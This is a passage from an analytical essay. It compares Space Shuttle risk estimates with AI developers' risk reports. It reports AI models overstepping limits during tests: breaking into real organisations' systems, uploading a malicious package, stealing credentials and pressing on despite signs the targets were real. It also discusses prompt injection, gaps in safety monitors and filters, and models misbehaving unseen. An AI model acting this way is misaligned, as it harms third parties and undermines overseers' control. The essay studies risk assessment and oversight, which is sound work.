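Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk stayed nearly level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, rather than falling steadily as engineers often assume it will when they fix the few faults each flight exposes. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA was not fixing the faults that contributed most to it. The large improvements came after the Challenger and Columbia accidents made those faults obvious.

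Benjamin and colleagues nevertheless fitted a smooth curve to the same results:

risk on flight *n* = 0.13 × e^(−0.018*n*)

A model in which the risk halves about every 39 flights gives 1 in 87 for the last flight, close to Hamlin's 1 in 90. It summarizes the thirty years fairly well, but it would have badly misled NASA as a forecast in 1985. It has the risk falling by more than a third over the first 25 flights, when in Hamlin's reconstruction the risk hardly fell at all. A safe flight made the Shuttle safer only if someone used it to find a fault and then repaired that fault.

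The risk also rose at times. In a 2013 follow-up paper, Hamlin concentrated on these increases. One came from NASA's decision to disable the ejection seats that the first four crews had. Without the seats, a failure was more likely to kill the crew, although the rockets were no more likely to fail. If the loss of the seats explains the whole rise in risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 10, then in the model they saved the crew in about one accident in six.

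Other increases in risk were unintended. NASA meant the Block II upgrade to the main engines as an improvement, but it raised the risk in at least one respect. The Shuttle also became more dangerous when NASA gave up some safety margin for more performance.

The largest increase that Benjamin and colleagues describe began with STS-88, in December 1998. To comply with a federal directive, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank. Many more pieces of debris then hit the orbiter, and the total risk rose by about 80 percent. The changes made after Columbia later cut the risk by about 35 percent. Taken by themselves, these two changes leave the Shuttle slightly worse off than before the switch:

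1.8 × 0.65 = 1.17

The rise in 1998 came after 92 flights, when most people would have called the Shuttle a mature vehicle. That same year, NASA's analysts calculated a total risk of 1 in 234, the lowest they ever produced.

### What an assessment before Challenger would have found

The retrospective estimate is higher than the older ones partly because some analysts did poor work or left out hazards they could have included, and partly because even a careful analyst would have missed or misjudged some hazards. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the second group of hazards, which they call unknown and underappreciated risks.

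They took Hamlin's list of the main accidents on the first flight and changed two entries, as though the Challenger and Columbia accidents had never happened. For a failure of a solid rocket motor, they put in the modern estimate of about 1 in 1,500. For damage from launch debris, they put in 1 in 940. The total fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. The difference shows how much the two entries had contributed before the change:

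1/12 − 1/42 + 1/1,500 + 1/940 ≈ 1/16

So nearly three-quarters of the first flight's estimated risk came from the two kinds of failure that later destroyed Shuttles.

By Challenger's last flight, a detailed assessment made without the lessons of the accidents would have put the risk of failure at about 1 in 50, a fifth of the later estimate of 1 in 10. The 1 in 50 figure is the most useful one for judging people in 1985, because a good analysis should have reached it without luck or foresight. It is 2,000 times management's figure and twice the engineers'.

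The factor of five depends on a debatable choice, however. The modern estimates that Benjamin and colleagues put in describe redesigned boosters and a tank that shed less foam. An analyst in 1985 would not necessarily have arrived at such low numbers. The Air Force review of 1983 had already used the history of solid rockets to estimate that a booster would fail about once in 35 launches. Putting that into the first-flight total instead gives

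1/42 − 1/1,500 + 1/35 ≈ 1/19

An analyst who relied on the base rate could therefore have come within a factor of two of the later estimate before either accident, though the danger from foam would have been harder to identify.

*The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) uses "underappreciated" for risks that people underestimate because they lack knowledge about the cause. It excludes risks that look small only because nobody has analysed them in detail, and it places both Shuttle accidents in the first group. That seems too kind in the case of Challenger, because NASA and Thiokol already had the damage records that linked O-ring trouble to cold weather, and much of what they lacked was analysis.

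### Other rockets and nuclear reactors

The Shuttle's true risk was several times the calculated one. Benjamin and colleagues looked for the same gap elsewhere and usually found one, which suggests that NASA's peculiar history may not be the explanation.

| System | Early risk compared with the known part | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | About 10 times | Failure record from 1957 |
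| Shuttle before its 25th flight | About 5 times | Hamlin's model, with and without the accidents |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times | Core-melt accidents compared with a 1975 prediction |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 times | Failure record from 1958 |
| Delta rocket | About equal | Failure record from 1960 |

The differences among the rockets make sense given their histories. The Soviet Union built the Soyuz family under extreme time pressure early in the Cold War. Atlas was also new, but its American builders had somewhat more time. Delta's engineers started from an existing rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, so many of the unexpected problems had already appeared by the time Delta flew.

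These ratios are less certain than they look. Hardly anyone made a probabilistic risk assessment of the early rockets, so Benjamin and colleagues had to infer how much of the early failure rate an analyst would have predicted. They also had to decide how many launches counted as early. For Atlas, they used the first 19, ten of which failed. Other researchers using the same data have obtained both higher and lower initial rates.

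The launch record is stronger evidence. Benjamin and colleagues' table covers rocket systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. For the 15 systems with at least five launches, 21 of the 75 launches that made up the first five of each failed, or 28 percent. The rate over all launches in the table was about 7 percent, so new rockets have typically failed about four times as often as the long-run average. This supports expecting early failures, but it does not show how many of them a good assessment would have caught.

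The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full-scale modern risk assessment, put the chance of a core melt at a nuclear power plant at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, four times the predicted rate. Two of the three happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of about 1 in 2,000, or ten times the prediction.

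Three accidents are a small sample, though. The predicted rate implied about 0.75 accidents, and the chance of three or more at that rate was around 4 percent. This is decent evidence that the prediction was too low for the world's reactors, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 12 times the predicted rate. The study was also about American reactors, and only Three Mile Island was one. Its analysts can hardly be blamed for not predicting Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different design.

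The causes of the reactor accidents resemble the Shuttle's history more closely than the numbers do. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked instruments to show them what was happening. The study had not included this weakness in its estimate of the chance of losing emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, people took actions that risk models of the time did not cover. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima as a known kind of accident, and even that is open to argument. Risk models accounted for combined failures of parts better than for operators' actions or for damage that one system might do to another, such as foam from the Shuttle's tank breaking its wing.

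The range from 1 to 10 is too wide to treat five as a constant. But the early risk was not clearly lower than the known risk in any of these cases, so an analyst who assumes that the unseen risks are zero will nearly always underestimate the total risk.

### Does the flight record agree?

The retrospective figures imply about 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, using the newspaper's version, and only one occurred. The probability of no losses was

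(8/9)⁹ × (9/10)¹⁶ ≈ 0.064

and the probability of exactly one was about 0.186. Adding them gives a 25 percent chance of doing as well as NASA did, or better. With 1 in 12 for the first four flights and 1 in 10 afterwards, it is about 29 percent. NASA would have been a little lucky, but not remarkably so.

Summed over all 135 flights, the smooth curve gives about 6.5 expected losses, but there were two. If the curve were right, the chance of two or fewer losses would have been about 4 percent. The curve is probably too high in places. Just after the booster redesign, for example, it gives a risk of 1 in 12, compared with about 1 in 17 from Hamlin's steps. If the true sum was nearer five, the chance of two or fewer losses rises to about 12 percent. This is not enough to reject the retrospective estimates, but it suggests that they are more likely to be too high than too low.

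Near misses suggest the opposite, and Johnson's chart of dangerous incidents shows many in the early years, even without the O-rings. On the first flight, a pressure wave from the boosters' ignition damaged the structure and the heat shield, and the heat of re-entry warped a landing-gear door. Two flight computers failed while the crew of STS-9 prepared to come home, and one never recovered. On flight 51-D in April 1985, heat burned through the protection on a wing flap. Three months later, trouble with temperature sensors shut down a main engine on 51-F less than six minutes after launch.

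Perhaps the narrowest escape came in June 1984, when the computers stopped a launch of Discovery six seconds before liftoff, after the engines had started. Orr reports that the software that day had a timing error in the commands that separated the boosters, with a 1 in 6 chance of causing trouble. In that case, the crew would have had about four seconds to switch to the backup computer. Engineers confirmed the danger in August, hours before another scheduled launch attempt, and NASA delayed the flight while they fixed the software.

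A vehicle with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would not have had a history like this. These incidents make a high risk believable, but they would be unsurprising at either 1 in 10 or 1 in 30, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate from them how many flights would be lost.

### Hindsight and "the real risk"

John Shannon, who managed the Shuttle programme, told Florida Today that NASA now understood "what the real risk was" but that "there was no way to know at the time".

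The total of 1 in 12 is a model-based estimate, and the actual risk may have been different. Each early flight had its own weather and parts, while Hamlin relied on a model of a generic mission that docks with the International Space Station. The first Shuttle flight lasted only two days and did not visit a station. This difference has little effect on the total, because the 2009 model gave meteoroids and debris, the main hazard that grows with time in orbit, a probability of only 1 in 277. The total depends much more on the failure probabilities of the old booster joints and the old foam, which analysts had to estimate largely from the accidents.

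Hindsight can distort estimates of the risk from individual faults. Suppose a vehicle has 20 hidden faults, each of which destroys it once in 500 flights, for a total risk of 1 in 25. After 25 flights, one fault has probably caused a loss. Investigators study that fault and may conclude that it was bound to destroy the vehicle about once in 25 flights, which is 20 times too high. They give the other 19 faults almost no probability, because nothing has drawn attention to them. Their estimate of the total risk is still about 1 in 25.

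In this example, an estimate made in hindsight gets the total risk about right but assigns it to the wrong fault. The Shuttle estimate may have the same problem to some degree. Its total is more trustworthy than its breakdown, in which boosters and foam account for nearly three-quarters of the danger on the first flight. Challenger showed that the joints were bad enough to fail once in 25 flights, but not that they were the Shuttle's worst weakness.

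An analyst may overestimate the risk by adding estimates for the two hazards known to have caused fatal accidents to a long list of others, or underestimate it by leaving out faults that never appeared in thirty years. These errors need not cancel exactly. The programme's record of two losses gives some reason to suspect an overestimate. It is reasonable to put the early risk somewhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 30, with Hamlin's figure at the pessimistic end.

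The general level of danger could have been known before Challenger was lost. More than two years earlier, the Air Force reviewers had estimated a failure probability of 1 in 35 from the boosters alone. Shannon's other statement, that nobody could have known, is true of the exact number and probably of the foam.

### What becomes of the engineers' figure

If Hamlin is right, the engineers who told Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100 underestimated it by a factor of ten. Even if the early risk was 1 in 30, the lower estimate, they underestimated it by a factor of about three.

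Some of the engineers' error came from looking mainly at the engines and boosters. Their rough estimate of 1 in 100 was still quite good compared with the 1 in 50 that a full assessment could have found at the time. It is close to the final figure of 1 in 90 only by coincidence, because they were estimating the risk of the Shuttle as it was in 1986. The Shuttle did not become about as safe as they had estimated until a quarter of a century later, after NASA had lost a second crew.

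The remaining factor of ten, between the engineers' 1 in 100 and the later 1 in 10, would have mattered to a planner. At the planned 24 flights a year, a risk of 1 in 100 meant losing a Shuttle about every four years. A risk of 1 in 10 meant 2.4 losses a year, so a fleet of four orbiters would have lasted less than two years. A planner using the engineers' figure could have seen that the Shuttle was not as safe as an airliner, but not that the planned schedule was impossible.

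### Making room for what the analysts miss

NASA has tried to build this experience into its rules for new spacecraft. Dezfuli and colleagues describe two limits on the probability of losing a crew. The safety threshold is the highest risk that NASA will tolerate when a vehicle first flies, and a design must meet it before NASA acquires the vehicle. The safety goal is a lower risk that the vehicle should reach after long use, and the programme must keep looking for improvements until it does. For crewed flights to the International Space Station, including commercial flights, NASA compares these limits with the mean result of a probabilistic risk assessment like the Shuttle's.

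NASA wants a vehicle to meet its safety threshold and also to be "as safe as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further gain in safety would require far too much money, time or loss of performance. A vehicle that comfortably beats its threshold still fails the second test if its builders ignored a cheap fix. The O-ring joint would have failed this test in 1985, since engineers already had ideas for a better seal.

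The threshold applies to the actual risk, but the assessment can calculate only the known part. NASA's thresholds did not themselves include a method for accounting for the difference. Dezfuli and colleagues propose a safety performance margin. The analyst estimates how much risk the assessment has probably missed, subtracts it from the threshold, and requires the calculated risk to be no greater than the remainder.

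Benjamin and colleagues suggest how large the margin should be, expressed as the missing risk divided by the known risk. The limit on the calculated risk is then

limit = threshold ÷ (1 + margin ratio)

If NASA would tolerate a true risk of 1 in 250 and the ratio is 4, the assessment has to come out at 1 in 1,250 or better. Their suggested ratios depend on the vehicle and on how people build it:

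| Circumstances | Margin ratio |
|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, with evidence that the risk has levelled off | 0 |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost and schedule | About 1 |
| New technology, under moderate time pressure with cost and schedule at least equal to safety, or under significant time pressure with safety ahead of both | About 2 |
| New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least equal to safety | About 4 |
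| Extreme time pressure, with safety well behind cost and schedule | Up to 9 |

The Shuttle belongs in the row with a ratio of about 4. It could have used a margin of zero only for its last ten flights, and a rocket that flew once a year would need more than a century to qualify for that margin.

The table is a sensible starting point but weak evidence. It has five levels and rests mainly on four families of launch vehicle, and the people who classified those programmes as hurried or unhurried already knew how each had turned out. Benjamin and colleagues call it an indication of typical size, not a rule. They also note that spacecraft budgets tend to overrun by similar factors. The Shuttle programme cost 4.6 times its original estimate, and the Hubble telescope 3.3 times. They suspect that the same optimism and complexity cause both problems. This is plausible, but a few famous overruns are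 not enough to establish it.

The margin also works only when applied to a full and honest assessment. Benjamin and colleagues exclude studies that knowingly leave out important hazards, such as NASA's 1998 study. Multiplying management's old figure of 1 in 100,000 by five would have given 1 in 20,000, which is no more useful.

One advantage of the method is that its margin lets NASA treat part of a newly discovered risk as already allowed for. When engineers discover a new hazard, the calculated risk goes up even though the vehicle is no more dangerous than it was the day before. Without a margin, the discovery looks like a failure, and a contractor close to the limit has a reason not to look too hard for hazards. The margin doesn't remove that reason entirely, because the calculated risk still has to stay within the limit.

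NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel has pressed for such margins. In its report for 2014, which Benjamin and colleagues quote, the panel discussed the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion capsule, which NASA chose to carry astronauts towards the Moon in its Artemis programme. It warned that their actual risk, especially on early flights, "could be significantly higher than the calculated or 'advertised' risk", and asked for a healthy margin between the two. NASA already required project managers to hold reserves of money, time and mass, but its safety policies had not required a margin for the probability of killing the crew.

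## What the case suggests about AI developers' estimates of their own risk

AI companies now publish assessments of how dangerous their own products are, as NASA did for the Shuttle. Some of their leaders also say that future AI could kill everyone. The Shuttle's history is more useful for judging the product assessments than the claims about future AI, because it mostly concerns known faults in a machine that was already flying.

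### Ratings of today's models and forecasts about later ones

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, rates their risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. In October 2025 the company's pilot report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that such behaviour would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low", though the model was significantly more capable than any earlier one. In August the company raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

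Each rating is a word rather than a number, and it is based on a written argument about how earlier models behaved, how the new one did in tests and how well the company monitors it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the published description of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" where the main text had "very low". In August it deliberately raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Readers could tell that the risk had risen, but not whether it had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

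The "High" and "Critical" labels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describe what a model can do, not how likely a disaster is. OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development.

Most of the forecasts are personal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave the best-known one in reply to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) quotes both. The other forecasts in the table come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

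| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, September 2026 | More than a 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, 2025 | A 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, May 2026 | A "non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet" |
| Paul Christiano, on joining OpenAI's board, September 2026 | A "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" |
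| Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company | Up to 20 percent |
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field | A 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction |

These forecasts do not contradict the ratings. Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" in the same post, according to a BBC report that The Overspill (2026) reproduces. If a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over ten years, each year would carry

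1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

or about 1 in 95. But Hubinger is mainly worried about AI that improves itself, which would put most of the risk in later years. At NASA, the Marshall engineers' 1 in 200 was evidence against Lovingood's 1 in 100,000, because they were answering the same question about the same engines. Hubinger's 10 percent is not evidence against "very low" in that way.

### "It worked last time"

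The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI, and Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument and agrees with it. Language models are unpredictable, and an attacker can mislead one by hiding instructions in text that it reads (prompt injection). Companies still let models take actions that matter. Usually nothing goes wrong, so over time the companies drop the human checks. Rehberger thinks they treat the absence of successful attacks as proof that they are secure.

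This is a good argument about attackers, and in one way the danger is worse than cold weather was for the O-rings, because an attacker can wait until the safeguards are weakest. It is harder to show that a particular company has gone through the process Vaughan described. Her evidence was a long trail of documents in which the same fault passed one review after another. The closest equivalent for AI is the developers' own series of risk reports.

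Those reports rely on earlier success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes "Experience with prior models" in its case that sabotage is unlikely. This is partly reasonable, since models trained in similar ways should behave similarly, but it also means that a mistake in assessing one model carries over to the assessment of the next.

A risk estimate based on comparison with an earlier model can quickly become outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, whose risk was rated "very low", and that it showed no new worrying traits. Six days later the company disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems. They included Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 in a different configuration. By 14 August, three weeks after the Opus 5 card, the "very low" rating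 had changed to "low". NASA had similarly cited its review of flight 41-C to accept the damage on 51-C. Opus 5 did better than the older model in later tests, but nobody could have known that from the comparison alone.

### What counts as a flight?

No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind these reports cover. The Shuttle's 24 safe flights were only weak evidence about whether its failure probability was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. AI's record is harder still to interpret because there is no agreed equivalent of a flight to count.

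Anthropic has compared 11 of its production models going back to the Claude 4 series. If each model is one trial, the method that gave an upper limit for the Shuttle's 24 flights gives

1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

so the record is compatible with a risk as high as 24 percent per model. But the company has also searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work, mostly from tests and training, and found no catastrophe there either. If each transcript is a trial, the rule of three gives a limit of

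3 ÷ 481,000,000 ≈ 1 in 160 million

The two limits differ by a factor of about 38 million. Counting transcripts greatly overstates the evidence of safety, because transcripts from one model share its flaws, and a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances could be missing from all of them. Counting models understates the evidence, since it treats months of varied use as a single observation. There is no agreed way to choose a count between the two.

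### Who gains from which estimate

NASA needed Congress to keep paying for the Shuttle, and AI companies need customers and investors. Nolan reports that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI hoped for more than $1 trillion. A finding that the current model was too dangerous to sell would have been extremely expensive. That is a reason to examine a rating of "very low" closely, though it doesn't show that anyone understated the risk. Anthropic raised its rating two months after filing for the share sale, which counts somewhat in its favour.

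The forecasts fit the NASA pattern much less well. NASA's managers gave lower figures than most of the engineers Feynman met, but Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, says that at his company "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That is one employee's impression, but the public statements of Amodei and Clark are consistent with it.

A frightening forecast can also be good for business. It implies that the technology is powerful, and a company that thinks itself careful can argue that it should build the technology before a careless one does. Axios reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing". Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt, and in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he points out that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. This makes him more credible, but it isn't evidence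 about the motives of people who stayed.

Coxon also claimed, in a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If so, their public forecasts are lower than their private ones. A reader who wants to correct for incentives therefore has to decide first whether those incentives raise or lower the estimates, which is hardly a problem with NASA's 1 in 100,000.

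### Reviewers who need an invitation

Before Challenger, NASA made outside analysts use its own experts' opinions as data, and their results were reassuring. Anthropic has given outsiders more freedom. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw unredacted drafts of Anthropic's pilot report and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) alongside it. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear, though some parts needed more analysis.

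The next review was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. The review did not show that the risk was high, since an unsupported conclusion can still be true. But METR publicly called Anthropic's argument inadequate, and Anthropic had given it the confidential material it needed to make that judgment. The interagency panel that rejected NASA's booster figure had official standing, whereas METR depended on Anthropic for access.

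A company can also refuse outside testing. Gaydio cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the result. NASA's safety offices were in a similar position when they depended on funding from the programmes they checked.

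### Four break-ins during tests

The best test of the comparison so far is a set of incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines them in detail. The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, which involve breaking into a target and retrieving secret text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a contractor's environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

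Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

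Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, was the first public account of the incidents. Anthropic then considered them closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes both reasoning biased towards convenient conclusions and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish a task. It also admits it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

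These faults developed in a similar way to the O-ring damage. Anthropic had already reported milder versions in earlier models. In one business test, Fable 5 found reasons to fix prices, which it had previously called unethical. The company writes that the incidents are more severe but not "categorically new", much as Mulloy used to call O-ring damage "within our experience base". Mulloy's phrase helped to clear the next launch, whereas Anthropic raised its risk rating, added tests for these faults and published the worst transcript. It also said that the incidents had changed its view of how much harm a familiar fault could do.

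A defender of the company can read the same events as fairly good news. Each model worked alone and stuck to its assigned task, and none tried to hide what it had done. The tests were deliberately run without the safeguards that ship with released models. Anthropic later ran Fable 5's cybersecurity filters on the three main incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three.

That result is some evidence for those filters, because the company had not built them for these particular incidents. It is weaker evidence for the new monitors, which the company built afterwards and tested on the cases that had prompted them. Another monitor, meant to catch sabotage and unusual recklessness, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A safeguard that would have worked is also a little like the second O-ring, which managers kept citing after NASA had formally stopped relying on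 it.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not cover some use between May 2025 and April 2026. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company then revised its earlier chemical and biological risk rating for the worse. The earlier rating had counted on protection that was partly missing, whether or not anyone misused the unfiltered chats.

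The incidents also show why a low overall rate can mislead. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found six runs that attacked real systems, or about 1 in 23,500. But in a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The overall rate was low mostly because such situations seldom arose, just as most Shuttles launched in warm weather. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in the exercise about 30 percent of the time. That looks like an improvement, but they took these actions only after writing that the exercise was simulated, which it was, so the rate may not carry over to real systems.

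Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how severe the problem was. None had combined an unsolvable task with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. Similarly, no Shuttle had launched at 31 °F before Challenger's last flight.

AI developers have been readier than NASA to stop work after a warning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one kind after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test. NASA never stopped a launch over the O-rings. But OpenAI still faced pressure to continue. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause, it began training a significantly more powerful model than its best public one, according to Nolan.

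### What the Shuttle cannot stand in for

Unlike O-rings, AI models become more capable from one version to the next, and some of the abilities that make them useful also make them more dangerous. A good record with weaker models may therefore be little evidence that a stronger one is safe. In April Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem when it found errors in its own training, monitoring and security processes. It judged the errors tolerable for Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

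AI developers' tests can also stop registering gains as models become more capable, whereas NASA's inspectors could measure a burned O-ring with the same ruler every time. In a report published on 14 August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, because this had happened to its most concrete tests. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists scores of 50.3 percent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 percent for Model 2 on a test of how well models could replace the company's researchers. Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July, before the release of Opus 5.

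Engineers could estimate a base rate of failure for the Shuttle's boosters from thousands of earlier rockets, but there is no agreed set of comparable systems for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone who compares AI with earlier software will start from a very low risk of extinction, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start from a much higher one. The choice of comparison largely determines the estimate before anyone considers evidence about a particular model.

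New rockets offer a loose analogy, since they fail about four times as often in their first five launches as rockets do on average. Every AI model is new in some respects, so AI models may never get past that early period. But a new model resembles its predecessors more than a new rocket resembles an old one, and engineers can run it millions of times before release, so it would be a mistake to assign it the failure rate of a rocket's first flight.

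Human extinction, the worst outcome, would also leave nobody to correct the estimate. The loss of Challenger discredited the management figure, and NASA learned from the loss of Columbia how dangerous foam was. AI developers can learn from smaller accidents in the same way, but any estimate of the risk of extinction has to come from argument and from those lesser events.

### The case that the forecasts are too high

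The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a world-changing tool like electricity and the internet, not a separate species, and that people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. On this view, a long record of ordinary use is evidence that AI is ordinary, and a break-in caused by a misconfigured test looks like a familiar kind of security failure. This reading has some support, because Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the contractor had isolated the tests properly. But it is less able to explain why Mythos 5 continued after strong signs that the systems were real.

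Others point to past alarms. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer was wrong, and it's fair to trust similar predictions less. But that was a confident claim about the near future, whereas Hubinger estimates a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade. If that risk were spread evenly, at about 1 in 95 a year, the chance of three years without a catastrophe would be about 97 percent, so three such years would be little evidence against the estimate.

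A better objection is that nobody has shown where such numbers come from. The BBC noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone. Axios describes 10 percent as researchers' shorthand for enormous uncertainty. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, which Nolan cites, gives some evidence for this. The typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about this happening through loss of control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent. The second outcome is included in the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording must have affected the answers.

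By this standard the forecasts are much less well founded than the engineers' figure for the Shuttle, which had test-stand failures and old rockets behind it. But the same standard applies to people who say the risk is negligible. NASA's 1 in 100,000 also lacked a calculation, and it was far too low. Someone who is 80 percent sure that AI is a normal technology with no risk of extinction, and gives the remaining 20 percent to Hubinger's estimate, should put the risk at about 2 percent:

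0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

To get from there to 1 in 100,000, this person would have to be at least 99.99 percent sure that AI was normal.

### Calculating the risk of a model

AI developers could improve on a one-word risk estimate by adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Anthropic's August report partly does this. It lists eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers. The company separates faults it already knows about from unknown ones, and considers how likely each type is, how much harm it could do and whether the company would stop it in time.

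Most of the steps in this argument then receive ratings such as "low" or "very low", which nobody can multiply. The probability that two "low" steps both occur is 1 in 400 if "low" means 1 in 20, but 1 in a million if it means 1 in 1,000.

The steps are not independent either. Much of the report's argument depends on current models being unlikely to be able to misbehave in secret. If that is wrong, the company may have misjudged both how common misalignment is and how often the company would catch it. The list of routes may also be incomplete, and the company's evidence that it is complete is largely that it tried hard to think of other routes.

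A safety case is a less numerical approach in which the developer writes down a claim that a system is safe enough, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects them. Anthropic's risk reports take much the same form. Critics can challenge a particular step in a written case, as METR did with Anthropic's section on automated research. But NASA's Flight Readiness Reviews also produced written reasons to fly, and a written case can still omit a hazard that nobody thought of. Its author also usually wants to conclude that the system is safe enough.

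So it matters who checks the argument. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises a pilot in which METR assessed misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies volunteered. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, which could eventually make outside review less dependent on companies volunteering.

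### Whether to set a number

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. These figures set a minimum severity. A numerical risk threshold would also set the highest probability that a developer or regulator will accept, as NASA's safety threshold does for a new spacecraft.

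Suppose a regulator allowed each company a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of such an event. Everyone would know what "low" meant, and a company could not relax its standard without saying so. For new technology built in a hurry, NASA's analysts suggested assuming that unknown risks are four times as large as the calculated risk. If the regulator included unknown risks in the limit on this basis, the calculated risk would have to be 1 in 50,000 per year or less.

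Nobody could check the result against experience. A company would need about 30,000 years without such an event to show at 95 percent confidence that it met even the 1 in 10,000 limit. The regulator would have to trust a calculation that depends on many judgments, and the company's analysts would know what answer they needed. NASA set 1 in 100,000 as an objective for its boosters and later quoted it as the risk. A threshold for AI could easily lead a company to report its target as its estimate in the same way, and the regulator to certify it.

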